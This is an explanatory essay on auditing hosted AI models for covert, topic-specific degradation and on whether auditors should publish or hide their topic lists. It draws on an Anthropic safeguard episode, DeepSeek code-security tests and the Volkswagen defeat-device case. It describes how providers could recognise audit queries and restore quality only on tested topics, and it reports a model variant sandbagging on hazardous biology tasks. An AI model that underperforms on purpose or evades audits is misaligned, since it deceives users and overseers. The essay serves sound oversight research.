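# Publishing or Concealing the Topic List in Audits of AI Models

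## Covert degradation on chosen topics and how an audit looks for it

Most people who use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, never have a copy of it. They send requests to a company's servers. That company, the provider, decides which version of the model handles each request, what hidden instructions to add to the user's words, and whether to change the answer before the user receives it.

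In covert degradation, a provider deliberately lowers the quality of its model's answers on some topics without telling users, and leaves the model at full strength on the rest. An auditor, a person or body independent of the provider that tests the model and reports on it, can look for covert degradation by asking many more questions than a user would.

### How a provider can weaken one subject

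Covert degradation usually starts with a classifier, a separate program that sorts incoming requests by subject. Requests that the classifier does not flag go through unchanged. For flagged requests, the provider can add instructions to the prompt that the user never sees. It can apply a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its output in a chosen direction. It can switch on a small set of extra weights, trained separately to make the model worse at the task. Or it can send the request to a cheaper model and return the answer under the better model's name. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this kind of substitution, starting from the premise that customers can see almost nothing of the model behind the interface they pay for.

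A provider can also train the weakness into the model instead of putting a classifier in front of it. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) catalogues ways to hide what a model can do. One is the "password-locked" model, which developers fine-tune to conceal a capability unless the prompt contains a password.

In all of these cases the user gets a normal-looking answer. If it is poor, the cause may be innocent, since language models give different answers to the same question on different runs and sometimes fail at tasks they usually manage. Even a decent answer may have been degraded, because the full-strength model might have done better. To tell, the user would need the answer the full-strength model would have given, which the provider has withheld.

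### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on June 9, 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), the 319-page safety document for the release, describes Fable as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but with extra safeguards. Three of those safeguards were visible to users. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, or about distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice.

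Anthropic would apply a fourth safeguard without notifying users. It covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as work on pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of chips for machine learning. Anthropic has since rewritten this part of the card, but Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, preserves the original wording. Anthropic would "limit effectiveness" by modifying prompts, using steering vectors, or applying parameter-efficient fine-tuning (the small set of extra weights described above), rather than by switching to another model. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The passage did not include a figure for how much worse the answers would be.

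Anthropic disclosed the policy in the card, but users could not tell whether it had affected a given answer. The disclosure was also easy to miss because, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) pointed out, Anthropic's launch post listed the three visible categories and left out the fourth. Critics learned of the policy by reading the card, not through testing, so the episode is no evidence that an outsider could have found the degradation by questioning the model.

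Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit also restrains people who would ignore those terms.

Anthropic later explained the silence in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on June 11. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which let the company ship quickly with very few false alarms. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had already guessed at a similar reason. Automated attacks on safeguards try thousands of prompts and keep whatever gets past the classifier, and a notice on every flagged request tells the attacker which prompts failed. A slight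 drop in the model's performance is much harder to optimise against. But the same essay raised a problem for this defence. If silence works better, why did Anthropic not use it for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the stakes look higher?

Critics objected quickly, and Goldman (2026) collected several of their objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic kept the full model for its own frontier research while weakening it for everyone else's. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why AI research did not get the same visible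 downgrade as the other categories, and took the difference as a sign that the motive was competitive.

The objections about feedback matter most for auditing. When users can see a safeguard fire, they complain about false alarms and the provider fixes some of them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* observed that a silent safeguard ends this feedback, and that its scope could then widen without outsiders noticing. The boundary of "frontier LLM development" was already unclear. The essay reports that some safety researchers could not tell whether it covered their projects and were reluctant to use Fable at all. As a result, a safeguard aimed at 0.03% of traffic cast doubt on a much larger share.

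Anthropic backed down within two days. It told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and made the safeguard visible. The system card's June 11 changelog records the change. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now went to an Opus model with a notice. In the API, the default was to block the request and return a reason. The change meant more false alarms, as Anthropic warned at the time. One person commenting on the essay reported a downgrade to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint, and added that the work was good enough that only the notice revealed the switch. This is one anecdote, but it directly illustrates how little a reader can tell from a single answer.

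Anthropic has continued to use visible fallback in at least some areas. On its page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, released in November 2026, the company tells customers that it routes many flagged cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models.

### Things that resemble covert degradation

When a model openly refuses, the user gets no help but knows it and can go elsewhere. Visible fallback, as with Fable's cybersecurity safeguard, lowers the quality of the answer, sometimes by a lot, but the user knows this and can take it into account.

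Ordinary weakness is harder to separate from covert degradation, because nobody announces it and models are uneven in ability. When chemists tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic, they found that it made arithmetic errors and could not write correct molecular notation, though it was near specialist level at other parts of the same work. Nobody had caused these weaknesses on purpose, but a tester who saw only the errors could not have known that.

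A model can also underperform on its own, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic noticed a mild case in a research variant of Mythos 5 from which it had removed the harmlessness safeguards. On a small fraction of hazardous biology tasks, the variant tended to consider refusing or doing worse than it could. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* distinguishes engineered concealment, which somebody builds, from emergent concealment, which arises without anyone designing it. Covert degradation is engineered concealment built by the provider.

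These distinctions depend on what the provider intended and what it told people, and test results show neither. An auditor can measure a gap in quality between topics and check whether the provider's documents mention it. The auditor can only infer from this evidence whether the provider intended the gap, and that inference is sometimes weak.

### A measured gap with no known cause

The security company CrowdStrike found this problem in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested the model on 50 programming tasks, varying one irrelevant detail in the instructions, which was whom the code was for. When the instructions didn't say, 19% of the programs were insecure. When they mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. The code was also significantly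 less secure when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and the model refused outright 45% of the time for Falun Gong.

CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights directly, so the cause lies in the model and not in a filter on DeepSeek's servers. The researchers thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write bad code. They tentatively suggested that training it to follow the Communist Party's line may, as a side effect, have given these names negative associations that affected unrelated work.

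These results warrant some caution. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of details, with 250 answers each, so the Tibet figure amounts to about 68 insecure programs, against about 48 at the baseline. If the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one comparison in thirty, and there were 120 comparisons to choose from. However, the significant results were concentrated in the subjects one would have predicted, which chance would not explain.

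*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes a later replication attempt that failed. Two of the triggers made no noticeable difference across 20 tasks with five answers each, or across 282 samples from a standard security test set graded by an automatic code checker. This is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike than it sounds, and the question is still open. A tester needs about 400 answers with the trigger and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 19% from 27.2% at the usual 5% significance threshold. Also, about 85% of the programs in the 20-task experiment were insecure without any trigger, so a trigger had little room to increase the rate.

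A single user has almost no chance of detecting the degradation, even if CrowdStrike's figures are exactly right. If a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is writing worse code for them, one insecure program should raise that estimate to only about 59%.

### An audit in outline

An audit compares many answers instead of relying on one. The auditor chooses topics, writes questions on each, puts the same questions to the model and to a reference, then measures and reports the difference.

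Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, carried out audits of nearly this form. They were looking for provider-specific slants and evasions, a broader target than lower quality, but the steps carry over. For DeepSeek-R1 they had another model write 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China, spread over 10 categories, and put them to eight models, which gave 800 answers. They then scored the answers in two ways:

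- An embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A model's score on a question was the average distance between its answer and the other models' answers, and its overall score was the mean over all questions. A t-test checked whether the target stood further out than the rest.
- A judge model graded each answer for evasiveness and slanted framing. The authors took the target's grade minus the median grade of the other models, question by question, and then the median of those differences. They checked the result by redrawing the set of questions at random 20,000 times.

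DeepSeek-R1 stood out clearly on the Chinese subjects when run on DeepSeek's own website, but not when run on Amazon's servers. Neither copy stood out on 100 questions about sensitive American subjects. Meta's chatbot showed a similar pattern on questions about Meta, while the openly available version of its underlying model answered much like the other models. Comparing two copies of the same model on different hosts rules out most innocent explanations, because an ordinary weakness would show up in both.

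A closed model like Fable may have no second host, in which case the auditor has to rely on rival models, earlier versions, or questions with known answers. Anthropic had the ideal reference because it could run Mythos 5 without the safeguards, a comparison that outsiders mostly cannot make. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos scored 88% and Fable 84.3%. About a fifth of Fable's attempts had triggered a visible safeguard and dropped to Opus 4.8.

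An auditor also has to choose which topics to test. Arbabi and Kerschbaum wrote that their method confirms a suspicion about a given domain but cannot list everything a provider might have altered, because the range of possible subjects is unbounded. Random sampling from ordinary use does not solve this. At 0.03% of traffic, a random thousand requests to Fable would have included an average of 0.3 affected requests. Broad headings can also miss altered topics, as a hundred questions on "computer science" could easily include none on chip design. If establishing a gap the size of CrowdStrike's takes 400 answers from the model and 400 from the reference, testing a thousand topics would require grading 800,000 answers, and the audit could still miss a narrower altered topic within any of them.

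Every audit tests only some topics, and the provider has an interest in knowing which. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* warns that a dishonest provider who recognises an auditor's queries can send only those to the genuine model. A provider who knows the topics could similarly restore full quality only on them. But if the auditor keeps the topics secret, outsiders can't judge whether it tested the ones that matter or whether a clean report means much. Should the auditor publish its topic list, and if so, how much of it and when?

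## What a topic list contains and which parts can be published

A topic list has seven parts, and an auditor can publish some and withhold others. The table defines each part and gives an example from an invented chatbot audit.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Topic universe | How the auditor divides up everything people might ask the model | 1,000 topics, from tax law to children's medicine |
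| Eligible pool | Which of those topics the auditor is willing to test this round | The 200 topics for which it has expert graders |
| Draw | Which topics it actually tests | 20 topics, picked at random from the 200 |
| Weights | How likely the auditor is to pick each topic, and how much the topic counts in the result | Equal chances, equal shares of the score |
| Test questions | The exact prompts within each drawn topic | 400 prompts on children's medicine |
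| Scoring rule | How answers become grades, and how large a gap counts as a finding | Doctors grade the answers against a reference model's; gaps above five points go in the report |
| Timetable | When the auditor tests and when it reports | Testing in March, report in June |

"Weights" can mean either a topic's chance of being selected or its share of the final score. An auditor could select topics with equal probability and still count children's medicine five times as heavily as film trivia in the score.

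### Who may know, and when

The auditor chooses whether to disclose each part of the topic list before the test, after it or never. The possible audiences are the provider, the public, regulators and other auditors. The provider can read anything the public can, so informing the public before the test also informs the provider. Regulators and other auditors can see a part in confidence, which lets them check the auditor's work without warning the provider.

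The topic universe is the safest part to publish in advance. A provider that sees 1,000 topics learns little about which 20 the auditor will test, and outsiders can point out missing topics. Publishing the eligible pool reveals more. An auditor could explain in advance how it chose the pool and publish the pool itself later, although a provider can sometimes reconstruct the pool if the explanation is precise enough.

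Timing matters most for the draw, because a provider that sees it before the test knows where to restore full quality. Publishing the draw after the test cannot change the answers already collected, and readers need it to know what a clean report covers. Until then, the auditor can file the draw with a regulator or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, called a commitment, which lets anyone check later that the topics stayed the same.

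If an auditor tests a model through the provider's servers, the provider receives every question, though it may not know which of its millions of requests came from the auditor. A report that names the topics and the exact dates makes those requests easier to find in the logs, so an auditor that wants to reuse its questions has a reason to be vague about dates. Other auditors need the exact questions to repeat the test, and the auditor can share them in confidence.

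Providers can reasonably ask for the scoring rule in advance to know what counts as a failure. But if the report includes only gaps above five points, a provider that knows this can degrade performance on a topic by four points without being reported. The auditor could publish the grading method and withhold the threshold. It would then have to prove that it had not picked the threshold after seeing the results, for example by giving the threshold to a regulator beforehand.

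A provider that knows the timetable can switch off all degradation for the test week, even if it knows none of the topics. After the audit, readers need at least approximate dates because models change. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested four chatbots in May and June 2026 for *Online Harms AI Audit*, and had to repeat the Gemini tests because Google released a new Gemini model partway through.

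### Granularity

Publishing a narrow topic helps a provider evade the audit more than publishing a broad one does. If the auditor announces that it will test "medicine", a provider that has been degrading its medical answers must answer every medical question at full quality while the test lasts to be sure of passing. If the auditor announces "children's doses of paracetamol", the provider can use a classifier to detect requests that mention that drug and a child's age, answer those at full quality, and keep degrading every other medical answer.

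But narrow names are more useful to readers of the report. A clean result for "medicine" might come from 400 questions about colds and headaches, which is little help to a parent who wants to ask the model about doses. An auditor can get some of both benefits by announcing the broad heading before the test and reporting the narrow topics afterwards.

Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, which measures whether a model is equally helpful to people on opposite sides of an issue, has topics at both levels. The test's public repository, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, describes 60 broad categories, such as police reform and abortion, which Anthropic divided into 150 topics. A provider that had only the categories would know to expect police reform, but because Anthropic also published the 150 topics, it can see which disputes about police reform to prepare for.

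Broad headings can also hide large differences in the results. When Steel and colleagues compared the two Gemini models, the share of attempts that got a harmful answer rose only from 58% to 62%. But successful attempts on child self-harm fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those on cyberbullying rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. The category samples are small, but someone who read only the total would have missed both changes.

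*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, reports a similar exception inside one of its headings. Researchers asked ten models to write flyers and limericks criticising leaders and governments. The models refused 14% of requests about five places where such criticism is safe, and 34% of requests about five where the authorities punish it. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 19 of 40 requests (47.5%) about Taiwan, which was in the safe group, but only 7.5% of those about the other four places in that group. A single figure for the whole group would have hidden this difference, and an audit that left Taiwan out would not have found it.

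### What the missing topics reveal

If a published list is complete, a provider also learns which topics the auditor will not test.

Suppose the provider in the invented audit has degraded a single topic. If it knows only the universe, it might reasonably estimate a 20 in 1,000, or 2%, chance that the auditor will test that topic. Once the auditor publishes the pool, the chance is 10% for each of the 200 topics in it and zero for the other 800. Once the auditor publishes the draw, the provider knows that the auditor will test those 20 topics and none of the other 980. The average chance across all 1,000 topics is 2% in every case because the auditor still tests 20 topics, but with each publication the provider learns more about which ones.

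This knowledge is most useful to a provider that can choose what to degrade. For example, a provider that wants to save money can send only requests on subjects outside the list to a cheaper model. Anthropic could not have done that with Fable's silent safeguard, because it wanted to limit one particular kind of work. A provider with that kind of aim would only need to check whether its subject was on the list.

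An auditor can weaken the inference by reserving the right to test topics outside the published pool. If 2 of the 20 tests in the example came from the 800 unlisted topics, each of those topics would have a 0.25% chance of being tested, compared with 9% for each listed one. A provider could no longer be certain that an unlisted topic would go untested, but it might well accept a risk that small.

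A topic list can also leave out languages, products and styles of conversation. The Oversight Board disclosed that it had asked all its questions in English, through cloud services for developers. It therefore did not test how the models treat the same requests in Thai or Turkish, or any filters that a company applies only in its own chat app. A provider that knew this in advance could have limited any degradation to other languages or to its own app.

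### What providers could learn from existing tests

Most published AI tests look for harmful or biased output. A harm test usually has a short list of categories, often based on a law. A provider that reads the list and makes its model safer in every category has done what the testers wanted. An audit for covert degradation cannot have a complete list because, as Arbabi and Kerschbaum noted, there is no limit to the subjects a provider might alter. A provider that reads the auditor's list can fix the listed topics and leave the rest degraded, so omissions are a bigger problem in a degradation audit than in a harm test.

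Anthropic disclosed the most, releasing the topics, all 1,350 pairs of prompts and the instructions for the model that grades the answers alongside *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Anthropic runs these evaluations before each model launch, so its own developers know every question in advance, and its competitors have been able to read them since November 2025. Providers can also see that the topics are mainly about American politics and that each conversation is one prompt long.

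This test measures something close to degradation. The grader compares two answers for depth, evidence and quality of argument, and would give a low score if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points. But both answers in a pair are about the same topic, so a provider that weakened everything its model wrote about abortion, equally for both sides, could still get a perfect score. To catch that, an auditor would have to compare the answers with those of a reference model.

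A provider that wanted to degrade one topic could also learn from the published weights how little its score would fall. Anthropic averaged all pairs equally, with about nine pairs for each of 150 topics, so a model that failed every pair on one topic would lose at most two-thirds of a percentage point. Anthropic regarded scores between 94% and 97% as similar. It suggested that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance in current debate, so some would count for more and others for even less.

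China's national standard for generative AI gives almost as much public detail, but it does not include the test questions. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on November 1, 2025, and lists 31 classes of risk, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Its reference method calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of 17 political and discrimination classes and at least 20 for each of the others. The assessor updates the bank at least monthly, draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and passes the model if at least 90% of its answers are free of the listed risks.

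The standard is mainly for providers, and a provider that assesses itself knows every question in the bank. One training measure it suggests is to build a bank of risk questions, optimise the model on it and test again. This is sensible for a harm test if the improvement carries over to questions outside the bank. Regulators and outside evaluators can use the same assessment method with their own questions. The provider would then know the classes, the minimum numbers of questions and the pass mark, but not the wording.

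Two parts of the standard address problems similar to covert degradation. One of the 31 classes, meant for sensitive services such as medical information, covers answers that contain no gross errors but "cannot help the user". The other part is a test for unnecessary refusals. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese culture, geography and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the questions drawn.

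But a provider can work out from the published numbers how much its model could refuse and still pass. In a bank of 500 questions with the minimum of 20 on geography, a draw of 300 would include about 12 of them. A model that refused every geography question and nothing else would refuse about 4% of the draw and pass roughly 95% of the time. A separate limit for each subject would catch it if the draw included enough questions on each subject.

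The benchmarking consortium MLCommons publishes only part of its AILuminate safety test, which covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, privacy and defamation. The categories, the grading scale and the exclusions are public. Each language has 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 for the official test. When MLCommons released the practice set, it put a tenth online for anyone to use and offered the rest on request. It keeps the official prompts private so that developers can't train their models on them.

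The practice and official sets are meant to be statistically equivalent. MLCommons had its suppliers write more than twice as many prompts as it needed, then divided them between the two sets. A provider can therefore use the practice set to estimate its official grade and see what the official questions look like, but it can't memorise the official questions. Private benchmarks often disclose their subject and keep their questions secret in this way, as with the 600 chemistry questions in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

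This arrangement would give limited protection to an auditor looking for covert degradation. A provider that degrades answers on particular subjects can recognise the subject of a request without having seen the exact wording. It could even train a classifier on the practice prompts to do this. Hiding the questions would help more if the practice set left out some of the narrow topics in the official one, but then the two sets would no longer be equivalent.

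Providers had much less notice of the McGill audit. Steel and colleagues took their categories from Bill C-34, which the Canadian government introduced on June 10, 2026, while the tests were under way. The bill's seven categories of harm, such as inciting violence and bullying children, had already appeared in an earlier bill that lapsed in 2025, so a provider could have guessed that Canadian researchers would use them. The researchers described the ten specific behaviours they tried to elicit only afterwards, in their report. Another model wrote new prompts for each conversation, so even a provider that had a transcript could not have predicted the exact wording of the next conversation.

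An auditor looking for degradation could copy this approach of public categories, undisclosed targets and new wording each time, but would have to penalise products for blocking harmless requests. Steel and colleagues counted only harmful answers, and Meta's chatbot came out as one of the two safest products even though it cut off 87% of its conversations, often at a harmless opening message.

The researchers left out excessive caution, arguing that the market largely corrects it because a product that refuses too much loses users to one that doesn't. This is plausible for refusals, but much less so for covert degradation, which users can't see.

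The Oversight Board seems to have given providers the least advance information. Its researchers questioned the models in March 2026 and published the report in July. A provider might have guessed the general subject from the Board's earlier cases about government pressure on social media, but probably not the ten places or the wording of the questions.

The report then gave readers nearly everything they would need to repeat the test: seven prompt templates with blanks for the place and the target, the full list of places, the model versions, and the criteria for a refusal. Those criteria are useful for finding degradation because the researchers counted flyers that were neutral about their target or praised it as refusals, along with open refusals. A user might take such a flyer for an honest attempt, and an auditor who searched only for phrases like "I can't help with that" would miss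 it.

Since July, any provider has been able to run the same templates on its own models. If the Board repeats the test unchanged, it will use a list that providers have already read.

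## The argument for concealing the topics

The argument for keeping an audit's topics secret until after the test has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The provider can vary the quality of its answers by topic.
2. It wants to pass the audit.
3. If it knows the draw, it can restore full quality on the drawn topics and nowhere else.
4. Therefore a clean result on announced topics is no evidence about the other topics.

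In The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026), Eli Talbert, a data scientist who works for the US military, considers it risky to publish a scoring system's rules when three conditions hold together: the people it scores have strong incentives to game it, they have the technical capacity to work out how inputs affect the score, and what the system measures differs from the outcome it should achieve. Credit scoring meets all three. Once borrowers understood the scores, an industry grew up to raise them without making anyone more creditworthy. In such cases, Talbert would show the details to regulators, auditors and vetted researchers, but not to the parties being scored.

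Talbert was writing about algorithms that judge people, so applying the conditions to audits is an analogy, with the provider in the borrower's place.

### Ability and motive

The first premise is hardly in doubt, because Fable's classifiers already vary quality by topic. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers do not trigger, and about as well as the weaker Opus 4.8 where they do. A dishonest provider could build the same system without telling users.

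However, the sorting is imprecise, as Fable's false alarms show. A provider that tried to restore quality on one narrow topic would probably miss some relevant questions and accidentally restore quality on some neighbouring ones.

The second premise depends on why the provider degrades its answers and what it would lose by failing an audit. Anthropic had disclosed Fable's silent safeguard, so it had little to lose if an auditor confirmed it. A provider that secretly sends questions on some subjects to a cheaper model, while charging for the better one, could lose customers and face lawsuits. Many providers may not want to cheat. Concealing the topics doesn't change what an audit finds at those companies, but an auditor can't tell in advance which ones they are.

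Companies have been suspected of behaving differently under scrutiny. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm that Meta ran with independent scientists. The study drew criticism because the algorithm had behaved differently during it than before. That does not show that Meta meant to mislead anyone. The motive is much clearer in the Volkswagen case, described below.

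### What an announced draw gives away

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also proved a result close to the third premise. They studied fairness audits, in which an auditor sends a platform a batch of cases and checks whether the answers treat groups equally and whether they look like an honest platform's answers. For the second check, the auditor needs what they call a prior, the set of models it would find believable given what it knows about the task. The auditor might build this set from a public dataset.

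If the platform knows the auditor's prior, it can always pass the audit. It knows which models are fair and which ones the auditor would believe, so it picks a model that is both, sends that model's answers to the auditor, and keeps serving the unfair model to its users. The proof assumes only that at least one model is both fair and believable. If there were no such model, the auditor could condemn the platform without asking any questions.

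In a fairness audit, the auditor can guard against manipulation by keeping its prior knowledge secret. For example, it can collect correctly labelled cases that the platform has never seen. An unfair platform has to change some of its answers to look fair, and those answers may conflict with the labels.

Keeping the answer key secret does not expose covert degradation, because the provider can let the full-strength model answer the auditor's questions and has no need to fake anything. An auditor looking for degradation therefore has to hide the topics themselves, which makes the case for secrecy stronger here than in the setting of the theorem.

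The conclusion follows if the provider can restore the announced topics perfectly. A clean result is then just as likely from a provider that has degraded other topics as from one that has degraded none. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the provider had degraded other topics should still think so after reading the audit report.

In practice an announced test is worth slightly more than that. The provider's classifier may miss some of the auditor's questions. The test can also find unintended weaknesses, such as the one CrowdStrike suspected it had found in DeepSeek-R1, because a provider can't switch off a weakness it doesn't know about. But a provider that covertly degrades its model knows about the weakness and can try to switch it off during the test.

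Talbert's third condition, the gap, depends on how many of the topics the auditor can cover. An audit measures quality only on the topics drawn, but users care about quality on whichever topics they ask about. If the auditor could test every topic, it could safely publish the list, since the provider would have to restore full quality on all of them to pass. If the auditor can test only 50 topics out of 1,000 and announces which ones, the provider can pass while still cheating on the other 950.

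### The odds with a secret draw

Suppose the provider has degraded 20 of those 1,000 topics, and the auditor secretly draws 50 at random. The chance that the first topic is not degraded is 980 in 1,000. If it is not, the chance for the second is 979 in 999, and so on. Multiplying all 50 fractions gives a 35.5% chance that the auditor draws no degraded topics, so the chance that it draws at least one is 64.5%.

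For N topics, of which D are degraded, and n drawn without repeats, the hypergeometric formula gives:

P(at least one degraded topic in the draw) = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. If the provider has degraded only one topic, the chance of drawing it is 5%. If the auditor announces the draw and the provider does not degrade those 50 topics, the chance of drawing a degraded topic is zero, however many others the provider has degraded.

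An audit can draw a degraded topic and still fail to notice the degradation. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for a related kind of cheating, in which a provider quietly answers some share of all requests with a cheaper model. When the provider swapped 10% of its answers, the test used 200 requests and caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. That figure does not apply to degradation by topic, but it suggests that a good test can miss a real problem fairly often.

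An 80% chance of recognising degradation in a drawn topic is a reasonable assumption. It is roughly what 400 answers from the model and 400 from the reference achieve for a gap the size of CrowdStrike's. With q for that chance, and assuming that the auditor's successes on different topics are independent, the formula becomes:

P(finding degradation) = 1 − Σ (1 − q)^k × C(D, k) × C(N − D, n − k) / C(N, n)

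The sum runs over k, the number of degraded topics in the draw. In the example, the auditor draws exactly one degraded topic 38% of the time and misses it in a fifth of those cases. It draws two or more 26% of the time and rarely misses all of them. Overall, it finds degradation about 56% of the time.

| Degraded topics out of 1,000 | Secret draw of 50 includes at least one | Auditor also recognises it | Announced draw, all 50 spared |
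|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 22.7% | 18.5% | 0% |
| 20 | 64.5% | 56.1% | 0% |
| 50 | 92.8% | 87.5% | 0% |

These odds leave out false alarms. If the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each topic, an honest provider will average 2.5 false findings across 50 topics. Cutting the rate to 0.1% per topic would lower the chance of any false finding to about 5%. But keeping the 80% recognition rate would then take roughly 900 answers from the model and 900 from the reference on each topic, or 90,000 graded answers for the whole audit.

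A clean report from a secret audit is real but not overwhelming evidence that the provider has not degraded any topics. If a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the provider has degraded 20 topics and a 50% chance that it has degraded none, a clean secret audit with 80% recognition should lower the suspicion to about 31%. If the reader suspects only a single degraded topic, the suspicion should fall to 49%, which is hardly worth the cost of the audit.

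So secrecy is much less effective against a provider with one narrow target, as Anthropic had with Fable. If only one of the 1,000 topics is degraded, the auditor would have to draw 950 to have a 95% chance of including it. If 20 are degraded, 138 would be enough. An auditor that suspects a particular topic does better to test it directly than to rely on a random draw.

Small samples are far better at catching cheating spread across all subjects. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a small fraction of requests cryptographically to catch providers that substitute models or overcharge. If a provider gave worse answers to 10% of all requests regardless of subject, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of those answers more than 99% of the time.

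### Volkswagen and the published test

The best-documented case of a company behaving well only under a known test comes from the car industry. Before selling a new model in the United States, a manufacturer must show that the car meets emission limits on a set of standard tests. A driver runs the car on rollers in a laboratory while instruments collect the exhaust. The rules of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) specify these tests precisely, as the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) explains. The main test lasts 1,874 seconds, and the published regulations set out how the car must speed up and slow down throughout. Strict rules make the results reproducible and let manufacturers know what they have to meet.

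Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the official emissions test. Christopher Grundler, who ran the EPA's transportation and air quality office, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in October 2015 that the software used inputs such as steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. When these matched the test, the car switched to a clean mode, and otherwise it polluted.

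EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of cars at about 590,000, from model years 2009 to 2016. In normal driving, the 2.0-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and the 3.0-litre cars emitted up to nine times the permitted amount. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

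The EPA did not discover this through its own tests. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions on the road and found them far too high. At the hearing, a congressman put the cost of their study at around $50,000 to $70,000. After the study, Volkswagen gave regulators several plausible technical explanations and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found emissions still high. Volkswagen admitted to the cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

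All three of Talbert's conditions held for Volkswagen. It had a strong incentive, since it could not sell the cars without passing. It had the technical capacity, and 31 minutes on rollers was very different from years on the road. The EPA had tried to reduce that difference by expanding from one standard test in 1972 to five, but it published all five, so a manufacturer could design software to recognise each one. Outside experts told the Inspector General's staff that they had expected penalties and reputational damage to prevent this kind of fraud.

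The published procedure was only one reason the EPA missed the cheating. The agency also told the Inspector General that diesel cars were too small a part of the market to merit special attention, and that Volkswagen had failed to disclose the software as the law required. Critics called the tests predictable and outdated (Daly and Krisher, 2015, *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*). Grundler disputed that the agency would never have caught Volkswagen without outside help. He said it had the equipment for road tests but used it on heavy trucks, which produced more of the pollution.

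On September 25, 2015, a week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA changed its approach. In *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, a one-page letter to manufacturers, Bunker (2015) announced that, in addition to the standard tests, the agency might test any car under conditions that "may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal operation and use". Bunker warned that the extra tests could take time and add mileage to the cars, but did not describe them. Grundler told the U.S. House of Representatives that the agency was "being careful not to share with the automakers" how it would run them. He added that inspectors could find a defeat device, the legal term for such software, without reading 100 million lines of code, by testing cars in unpredictable ways and measuring what came out of the tailpipe.

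In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal defeat device in diesel Jeep Grand Cherokees and Dodge Ram trucks. The EPA Office of Inspector General credited the new screening tests with the finding, and experts it interviewed called them the key control against such devices.

The Volkswagen case only partly supports the argument for secrecy. The EPA's new tests were both harder to predict and closer to ordinary driving, and the record doesn't separate the two effects. The West Virginia researchers caught Volkswagen by testing cars on the road, not by drawing tests at random from a hidden list. Even if the EPA had announced that it would test diesel cars on ordinary roads, the cheating software might still have failed, because it would have had to distinguish a test drive from any other drive.

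Cars are also easier to audit than hosted models. A regulator can take a car away, run it repeatedly and inspect its software. Volkswagen's code had to infer from a few sensors whether the car was being tested, and the company's engineers weren't monitoring cars after they were sold. An AI provider receives every question on its own servers and can change the model overnight.

### What the provider learns from the questions

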